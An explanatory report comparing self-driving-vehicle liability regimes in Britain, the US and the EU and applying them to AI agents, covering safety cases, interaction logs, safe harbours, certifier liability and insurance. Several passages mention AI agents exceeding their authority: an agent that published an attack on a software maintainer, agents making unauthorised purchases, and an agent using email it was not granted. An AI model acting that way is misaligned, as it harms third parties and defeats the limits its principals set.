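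The draft sets the minimum safety standard at the level of a careful and competent driver. This is stricter than the level of an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents still thought it too low for machines with better sensors than humans have. In an earlier consultation, 56% supported the standard and 39% opposed it. The government argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could save lives.

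The draft contains no numerical target either, since British fleets will be too small at first to produce statistically significant results. The best evidence so far comes from the American robotaxi company Waymo. Its research found that its cars, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. This is encouraging, but it compares one company's cars with ordinary American drivers, not careful ones. The mileage is also only about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to support a claim about deaths.

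Officials plan to assess behaviour instead, much as driving examiners do. Assessors can't assume that software has the common sense examiners take for granted in a human learner, so they need other evidence as well. Draft United Nations rules, expected to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt them, would require manufacturers to submit a safety case and show how they manage safety.

### The company, the person in the seat and the operator

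Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The company must have a good reputation and enough money, and it is listed in a public register. If the vehicle commits an infraction, the government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or compensate other road users, or suspend the authorisation. Giving officials false safety information, or withholding information they require, can lead to five years in prison. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions.

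The *user-in-charge* is a person who could take control from where they sit but is not driving. They commit no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. They must still be fit to drive, so a drunk user-in-charge breaks the law even if the car drives perfectly.

This immunity can end when the car issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over within a set time. The demand must be noticeable and allow enough time to respond, and the car must cope safely if nobody responds. Once the time runs out, the user-in-charge becomes responsible for the driving, except for offences caused by the car's failure to cope safely. People also lose their immunity if they tamper with a car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to.

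Vehicles with nobody in charge on board, such as robotaxis, will need a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during each journey. Using one on a public road will be a crime unless it is authorised and has licensed oversight, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

### The insurer pays first

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for injuries and most property damage, but not for damage to the vehicle. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that victims may also benefit from the government's new power to order companies to provide redress.

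No court has had a chance to apply the insurer's duty. The 2018 law covered only vehicles on the transport secretary's list, which was still empty in June 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). The 2024 Act replaces listing with authorisation.

### One crash through the British scheme

Suppose that in 2028 Maya is reading in the driver's seat while her authorised car drives itself through a town. It turns across a cyclist's path and breaks his leg.

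| Question | Who deals with it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist? | Maya's insurer | Records showing that the car was driving itself and caused the crash |
| Can the insurer recover the money? | The insurer and the company behind the car, in court if necessary | Sensor data, software version, design and test records |
| Did Maya commit an offence? | Police and prosecutors | The time of any transition demand; a breath test |
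| Should the company face a penalty, or the car lose its authorisation? | The government's regulators | Crash data, the safety case, reports of similar incidents |
| How can others avoid such a crash? | Independent inspectors | Any of this evidence, and interviews |

The insurer pays the cyclist for his injuries, lost wages and bicycle. If he was riding at night without lights, a court could reduce the amount. To recover its money, the insurer must show that the company was itself liable to the cyclist, for example through negligence or a defect. Proving this can be as hard for the insurer as it would have been for the cyclist, but the insurer can afford experts and may have dozens of similar claims. The rule's main advantage is that it moves the technical dispute to parties who can pay for it.

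Maya has to prove that she was the user-in-charge. Suppose the car issued a transition demand 12 seconds before the crash and gave her 10 seconds to respond. She would have lost her immunity two seconds before impact, unless the crash happened because the car failed to cope safely. A three-second error in the car's clock could affect whether a court convicts her.

The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) therefore covers data recording in detail. Draft UN guidelines would have each car record when it starts and stops driving itself, when a human brakes or steers, and when it detects a collision. After a crash, it would also keep sensor data and the commands its software gave. The department is considering whether to require companies to keep insurance-claim data for 39 months, which would cover the three years in which an injured person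 can usually sue, plus three months to retrieve the records.

The inspectors work like air accident investigators. They look for causes and must not express an opinion on blame, although readers can draw conclusions from their findings. Engineers may speak more freely to them than to a regulator that can fine their employer. That benefit depends partly on whether courts can use the inspectors' reports, which the Act leaves to later regulations.

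Maya's crash cannot happen yet, because the authorisation scheme is not in operation. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first paid rides in self-driving cars on 3 September without such a permit. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars have ordinary private-hire licences. A licensed driver must sit behind the wheel and remains legally responsible throughout. At that time, no operator had completed even the first stage of the new permit process in London.

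### Permits, recalls and tickets in the United States

American law divides safety approval and liability among separate authorities. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle standards, but manufacturers certify their own compliance, and the agency mostly acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. States decide who may operate driverless vehicles. California requires one permit to test or deploy them and another to carry passengers. Injured people can sue for compensation, and a jury may decide what they receive.

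A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 involved most of these authorities. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Its software had not detected that she was underneath, and pulling over is normally the safe thing to do after a collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, and later admitted giving NHTSA a false report.

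In September 2025, Californian police could give traffic tickets only to a human driver, so officers in San Bruno who stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026 a state law, AB 1777, has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the state's motor vehicle department can consider it when deciding whether to restrict a permit. A $200 fine would have little effect on a large company. Forty notices about the same junction would show that the software has a fault, and the department can stop the cars until the company fixes it.

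### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone and was bending down to look for it when the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside it with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. He was severely injured. McGee settled with the plaintiffs, who also sued Tesla.

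In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. CBT News reports that Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in total losses is $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had argued that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective.

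In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business group, argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury blamed the driver most. That is a weak argument against punitive damages, which concern how badly Tesla itself behaved.

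The size of the punitive award is easier to attack, since it is nearly five times the compensation Tesla owes. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times compensation, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share.

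The British scheme would have treated McGee as an ordinary driver, because Autopilot needs supervision and would fail the self-driving test. His insurer would have had to compensate the victims for his carelessness, but Tesla would have had no authorisation for regulators to withdraw. Britain is also introducing rules on marketing automated vehicles, to prevent drivers from confusing driver assistance with self-driving. The rules will come into force on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

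*Benavides* is also a good argument for the British plans on data. Tesla had said it did not have some of the crash data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. The case is still on appeal more than seven years after the crash. But the trial exposed Tesla's design decisions to public scrutiny, whereas an insurer and a manufacturer might settle privately.

### UL 4600 and the computer driver

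UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard, first published in 2020, for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the safety case should address, but does not set a required mileage or score. An assessor independent of the developers checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it.

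Developers must also choose *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is false. If one claim is that the car leaves cyclists at least 1.5 metres of space, the developer counts how often its cars come closer on the road. If there are too many close passes, it must correct the car or the safety case. A UL 4600 safety case could support an application for British authorisation, though the Act does not require one.

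Even a thorough safety case can be wrong, and someone must then pay for the harm. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, propose that legislatures recognise a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human. The manufacturer would be liable for negligence if the car did something a careful human would not have done. A pedestrian hit by a car that ran a red light would not need to examine the car's code or propose a safer design to prove negligence. Rhode Island's 2025 bill would apply a similar test to AI systems in general.

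Koopman and Widen also address shared control. They would give a person at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before a court could blame that person for not responding. The British Act requires enough time to respond but does not specify how long.

One objection is that a human standard is too low for a machine that can see in all directions and react faster than any person. A manufacturer might escape liability for a crash that no human could have avoided but a better computer would have. The proposal partly addresses this by leaving product liability claims available, so the human standard is only a minimum.

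Manufacturers could object that this duty of care is too strict, because even a very safe car will sometimes make a mistake that a careful human would not. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, suggested in 2017 that courts look at a fleet's overall record, and that a design which at least halved the crash rate in testing should generally count as reasonably safe. But such a record would be hard to establish before sale and would do little for an injured pedestrian. The duty of care would still reward safety, since a manufacturer whose cars crash less often would pay less.

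Some of a self-driving car's decisions have no human equivalent, which makes it harder in practice to compare the car with a careful human driver. For example, human drivers do not have to choose between two sensors that disagree. Courts would have to judge the resulting manoeuvre and ignore its cause. This works when a car runs a red light, but less well when it stops for no visible reason. British regulators do not rely on the comparison alone, because they can also examine the safety case.

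### What would work for AI agents without a vehicle

The named company is the easiest feature to copy for AI agents. An injured cyclist can look up which company is responsible for a self-driving car, and a law could give the victims of an AI agent's mistake the same right. Registration would be less reliable, because a software identifier is easier to hide than a number plate. The offence of withholding safety information would also be appropriate for AI developers, since they too hold most of the evidence.

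Limiting authorisation to a bounded operating area, such as certain roads for a vehicle, also works for some AI agents. An authorisation for a purchasing agent could list the tools and websites it may use and set its spending limits. A general-purpose assistant would be much harder to confine without losing the versatility people buy it for. Deliberate attempts to trick the system are also more common on the internet than on most roads.

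The rule on transition demands would have helped in Alice's case. A self-driving car in Britain has to stay safe when its user does not respond to a transition demand, and the same rule would have required Alice's assistant to stop while she slept, even if that meant she missed the class. Stopping is usually easier for software than for a car in the fast lane, although an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's data may leave the data in a mess.

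A human benchmark makes sense for jobs that people already do to a known standard, such as booking travel or paying invoices, although even these jobs have no equivalent of a driving examiner. The benchmark is of little use for an AI agent that coordinates hundreds of other agents.

Compulsory insurance would be the hardest feature to copy for AI agents. Motor insurers have decades of records, and most crashes happen independently of each other. A flaw in one popular model could make 100,000 agents send money to the same fraudster in an afternoon, leaving insurers with all the claims at once. Self-driving cars share software, so they have some of this problem, but each can be in only one place at a time. The British rule also covers injury and property damage, whereas AI agents mostly cause financial losses. A legislature could start by making insurers pay first for unauthorised purchases,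 up to a fixed amount per customer and per incident.

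## How courts, legislators and insurers use assurance evidence

If the law made insurers pay first for an AI agent's unauthorised purchases, they would try to recover the money from the companies behind the agent. Both sides would then argue over those companies' test reports, certificates and interaction logs. The value of these records in court depends on what the claimant has to prove, and a report that helps a company in one case can hurt it in another.

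### Following a standard is evidence of care

In a negligence case, a company that followed industry practice has a good argument but not a complete defence. The leading American case concerns two tugboats, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, which were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank one barge from each tow. A weather station had forecast strong winds, but neither captain heard the broadcast because their own radios were not working. Four other tows had already taken shelter after an earlier forecast. Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had followed industry practice.

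In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for lacking working radios, although the industry had no settled custom of carrying them. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A radio cost little and would have brought two weather forecasts a day, and for Hand it was enough that some owners had seen the need for one. A court could reason the same way about AI agents. Some coding tools already ask for approval before risky steps, so a vendor whose product never asks would struggle to defend itself by citing the lack of an industry standard.

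*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the tugboat case to argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force. A court could treat NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a description of reasonable practice, even though no federal law requires companies to follow it. A developer would then have to explain why it ignored the framework, but following it might not be a sufficient defense if the framework left out an obvious precaution.

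Mandatory rules carry more weight. In many American states, breaking a safety statute is negligence in itself if lawmakers wrote it to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. Obeying the statute does not conclusively prove reasonable care.

A court would also ask whether the standard covered what went wrong. If the purchasing AI agent accepts a $5,000 offer by email, a certificate for the vendor's management system proves very little. A report from testers who tried to provoke that mistake in the version the firm was using would be much better evidence. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to treat a system's safety features as a stand-in for the standard of care, so that a missing approval step would count against a developer and a well-designed one would protect it.

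### Disclosure, presumptions and defences in the EU

Assurance records affect whether a claimant can prove a defect and whether the manufacturer can use one of the defences under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), although evidence of care is not itself a defence. The rules apply to products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December.

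| Rule | When it applies | Effect on assurance records |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible | The court can order the company to hand over relevant tests and logs |
| Presumed defect | The company fails to disclose, the product breaches a mandatory safety rule aimed at that risk, or it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | Withholding a bad report can be as damaging as producing it |
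| Presumed cause | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Logs may show that something else caused the damage |
| Excessive difficulty | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Clear records may make this presumption unnecessary |
| State-of-the-art defence | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time | A failed test of the same kind destroys the defence |
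| Legal-requirements defence | Complying with legal requirements caused the defect | Following a voluntary standard is not enough |

The company can rebut any of the presumptions. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. They can also require the company to present its evidence in an understandable form instead of giving a householder raw logs.

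Breaching a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that a product is defective, whereas compliance is only one of the circumstances that a court considers. If AI agents come under more safety rules, claimants will therefore find defects easier to prove, but companies will not gain an equally strong defence.

The state-of-the-art defence depends on the *objective* state of knowledge, so a company cannot benefit from having run no tests or from belonging to an industry that runs none. The relevant period includes the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control. If an AI agent receives regular updates, a weakness that researchers publish two years after launch could therefore probably defeat the defence.

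### One set of test records in two claims

Suppose the maker of an AI agent that controls home heating simulated 5,000 frosty nights before launch, and the agent switched the boiler off on 12 of them. Engineers added a sentence to its instructions forbidding this, simulated another 1,000 nights without a failure and released the product. One engineer had proposed a few lines of ordinary code to keep every house above 5°C. The team noted that it would add them later.

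After a hard frost, a householder sues over burst pipes and ruined floors. Her plumber's report and thermostat readings make the claim plausible, so the court orders the maker to disclose its tests. The tests include 12 failures, which show that the defect could have been discovered and so rule out the state-of-the-art defence.

The second round of tests is weaker evidence than it looks. If the new instruction had changed nothing, the maker would still have had about a 9% chance of seeing 1,000 nights without a shutdown. Even if the instruction helped, the result rules out only shutdown rates above about 1 in 330 nights. Across 20,000 homes with 30 frosty nights a year, there could still be up to 1,800 shutdowns each winter.

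If the maker refused to disclose these records, the court would presume that the product was defective. Burst pipes are a typical result of losing the heating in a frost, so the court would also presume that the defect caused the damage. But if the maker disclosed the records, and the interaction log showed that the boiler had run all night and that water pressure had dropped at 2 a.m. because of a cracked valve, the claim would probably fail.

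Water from the burst pipes also ruins the stock of a shop next door. The Directive does not cover property used only for business, so the shopkeeper has to prove negligence, and the main issue is now what the maker knew and did. The maker can say that it looked for the problem, found it and tried to fix it. The shopkeeper should win by replying that the 5°C limit would have cost almost nothing and that the maker's own engineers had thought of it.

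If the maker had added the limit and the boiler had failed in a way nobody anticipated, the same test programme might well have defeated the shopkeeper's claim, but the maker could still be liable to the householder.

### Interaction logs as evidence

The interaction log supplements earlier test results with a record of what the system did on the day of the accident. Yao proposes that developers or deployers preserve records of prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions, changes in the system's state, and checks that the AI agent was still pursuing the user's goal. The log should also identify the model version and the exact instructions in force. Without these details, an expert cannot repeat the task under the same conditions.

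The evidence is often scattered. Yao expects that a court considering the AI agent that published an attack on a software maintainer would need configuration files, scheduled tasks, draft posts, publication times and records of which model was running. Logs should also show whether the user had switched the agent to an autonomous mode.

In Alice's case, Company Y controls the assistant's log, so it decides what to record and how long to keep it. The cloud provider Z has its own server records. The people whose documents leaked have neither set of records. Privacy is a better reason to keep little than storage costs are. A personal assistant's log may contain other people's emails, whereas 100,000 tasks at 200 kilobytes each fill only about 20 gigabytes. Y could delete the details of routine tasks after a few weeks and keep those of payments, publications and access to other people's systems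 for longer.

Yao would hold missing or selective logs against the company that controlled them, but the existing American rule is narrower. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party intended to deprive the other side of them. If the loss was careless, the court can do no more than is needed to cure the harm to the other side. The rule also covers only records that the party should have preserved for litigation, so a company that never created a log has not broken it.

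The EU rules leave a similar gap, because a company must disclose only the evidence it has. The Directive's preamble narrows the gap by extending the presumption of defect to products without the logging functions that the law requires. The AI Act will require such functions in high-risk systems, but most AI agents that shop or book travel are not high-risk. Yao's proposal would help most with those agents, because it treats inadequate logging as evidence of a defective design.

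### Whether companies will write less down

In the heating example, a cautious lawyer might advise the maker not to record the 12 failures, or not to run the tests, because an engineer's warning that managers ignored is some of the strongest evidence a claimant can find. Companies can keep their lawyers' advice confidential, but they generally cannot keep test results confidential by sending them to a lawyer.

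Kierans and colleagues reply that good records reduce liability for responsible developers. They draw on research by Decker and Rauhut on nuclear security, which included work with judges, lawyers and insurers. The research found that thorough records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure to liability and make insurance and finance easier to obtain. Failing to keep such records can lead to much worse outcomes. Another study they cite found that the management of nuclear power in Japan before the Fukushima disaster had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

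This is encouraging, but nuclear operators have to keep extensive records anyway, and in the United States the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps their liability. A startup with one product and little insurance might reasonably expect a bad test report to do it more harm than good.

Some rules reduce the legal risk a company takes when it finds and fixes a fault. In American federal courts, claimants generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. Under the Directive, releasing a better version does not by itself make the older one defective. Neither rule protects, or should protect, a company that finds a fault and doesn't fix it. For systems that could seriously harm strangers, the best way to keep companies from gaining by not looking for faults is to make some testing and logging compulsory.

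### Safe harbours in Texas, California and Colorado

A safe harbour protects companies that meet specified requirements from some or all liability, which could give them another reason to test. The three states have tried quite different versions.

| Law | What the company must do | What it gets in return |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, in force since January 2026 | Discover its own violation, for example by testing, or by internal review while substantially following NIST's framework or a similar one | A defence against state penalties |
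| California's SB 813, early version | Have its model certified by a state-designated private body when the injury occurs | A presumption that it took reasonable care |
| California's SB 813, as enacted | Have an audit under a standard identified through the law | Evidence that is relevant but not conclusive |
| Colorado's 2024 law, now repealed | Find and cure a violation while following NIST's framework or an equivalent | A defence against state enforcement |
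| Colorado's 2026 law | Comply from 1 January 2027 | A statement that early enforcement will focus on the worst violations |

The Texas defence rewards companies that look for their own mistakes, and they can use whichever recognised framework suits them. But NIST's framework has no pass mark, so a company cannot be sure that it has "substantially" complied. The defence also has limited reach, because the Texas law mainly prohibits intentional misuse, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm, and only the attorney general can enforce it. It would not affect a negligence claim against the maker of an AI agent.

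*California.* The early version of SB 813 would have done far more for developers. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a certified developer sued for personal injury or property damage would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The law firm Pillsbury expected this to reduce regulatory uncertainty and encourage responsible innovation. The presumption would also have given developers a strong reason to pay for certification. But an injured person, who already has less evidence than the developer, would have had to rebut a presumption based on a certificate the developer had paid for.

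Legislators dropped the presumption from the bill. By July 2026 it had a minimum standard for obeying state law and an advanced one for systems that went substantially further, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but legislators dropped those too. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Audits remain voluntary. Because the Act focuses on who may be a verifier, lawyers may well argue about which audit standards count in court.

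Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from doing covered audits starting in 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, defends it in a California Senate press release as a voluntary and flexible framework.

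The final rule on evidence is close to what a court following *The T.J. Hooper* would do anyway. That is sensible while nobody can certify a general-purpose assistant as safe, but it gives companies little new reason to volunteer. Illinois instead requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers under a law signed in July, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

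Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) explains that the new law is narrower and covers automated decision-making. A company that planned to use the old Act's NIST defence would have to find equivalent protection in the new one.

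When businesses asked for more time to comply, the state's Department of Law replied that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and use appropriate discretion. This lets officials be lenient with companies that are still learning the rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the statement does not bind future enforcement or define the violations it mentions. The Chamber wants a 12-month delay, a grace period or staged deadlines, or failing that a formal chance to correct violations. Its criticism is fair, and the statement also does little to encourage assurance, because a company can benefit from it without testing anything.

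Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technology is better left to general legal principles, because specialised statutes date quickly and large companies shape them to keep out competitors. A safe harbour tied to a named framework is vulnerable to both problems. But general principles are slow to produce guidance. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the barges sank in 1928 and the appeal court ruled in 1932, and a developer might release a dozen models in that time. A rebuttable presumption, limited to tested uses and to the version the auditor examined, would be a reasonable compromise once auditors have better tests.

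### When the certifier is liable

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone that regulators had not approved. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had assessed PIP's quality system under the EU's rules on medical devices. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced every one in advance. French authorities stopped sales of the implants in 2010, and PIP became insolvent, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland.

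Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice decided in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards other women.

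The duty to follow up warning signs would suit AI auditors too. Suppose an auditor tests a purchasing AI agent without email access and then sees outgoing messages in its logs. If the auditor certifies the agent without asking about them, it should be liable for the resulting losses, at least to people it could expect to rely on its work. Making auditors liable for every failure would be excessive, since few firms would audit AI agents if a $100,000 job could lead to a $50 million claim.

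California's new law does not settle whether an injured person can sue a verifier, but there is a local precedent. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeal court allowed her to sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation, although the publisher had not made or sold the shoes.

### What insurers cover and what they charge for

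Many ordinary business policies were written before AI agents existed and neither include nor exclude them, so an insurer may find that it has covered the risk without charging for it. Some insurers have responded with exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. A company that relies on its general policy should check whether it covers AI agents before giving one a payment card.

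Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that policies developed by the startup Armilla and sold through Lloyd's of London pay for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The insurer has to assess the tool first, so the test results help determine both the price and what counts as a failure. The startup behind the AIUC-1 standard links assurance to cover more directly by selling insurance for AI agents that it has certified.

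Suppose a firm wants cover for 100,000 email negotiations a year, and each unauthorised commitment costs $5,000. If the agent has completed 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean $500,000 of losses a year. With 30,000 clean trials, the upper figure falls to $50,000. The insurer would charge less than the upper figure in either case, because the true rate may be far lower, but it could offer a much lower premium after the larger number of trials. It could also limit its risk by capping each payment, making the firm bear the first part of any loss and requiring it to keep interaction logs.

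Tests are less useful for estimating the risk that one faulty model will cause thousands of claims at once. Past claims would help, but there are few. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 reported AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. Insurers cannot calculate a premium from that count, because the incidents range from fake images to serious injuries and nobody knows how many uses of AI went well.

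Insurers have much better data on self-driving cars than on AI agents. In a study published in December 2024, researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found nine liability claims for property damage and two for injury over 25.3 million driverless miles. They would have expected 78 and 26 from human drivers. Waymo was studying its own cars, and two injury claims are a small number, but insurers can work with figures like these because they know how far the cars travelled. To provide similar data on AI agents, companies would need to report the number of tasks, the number of failures and the cost of each failure.
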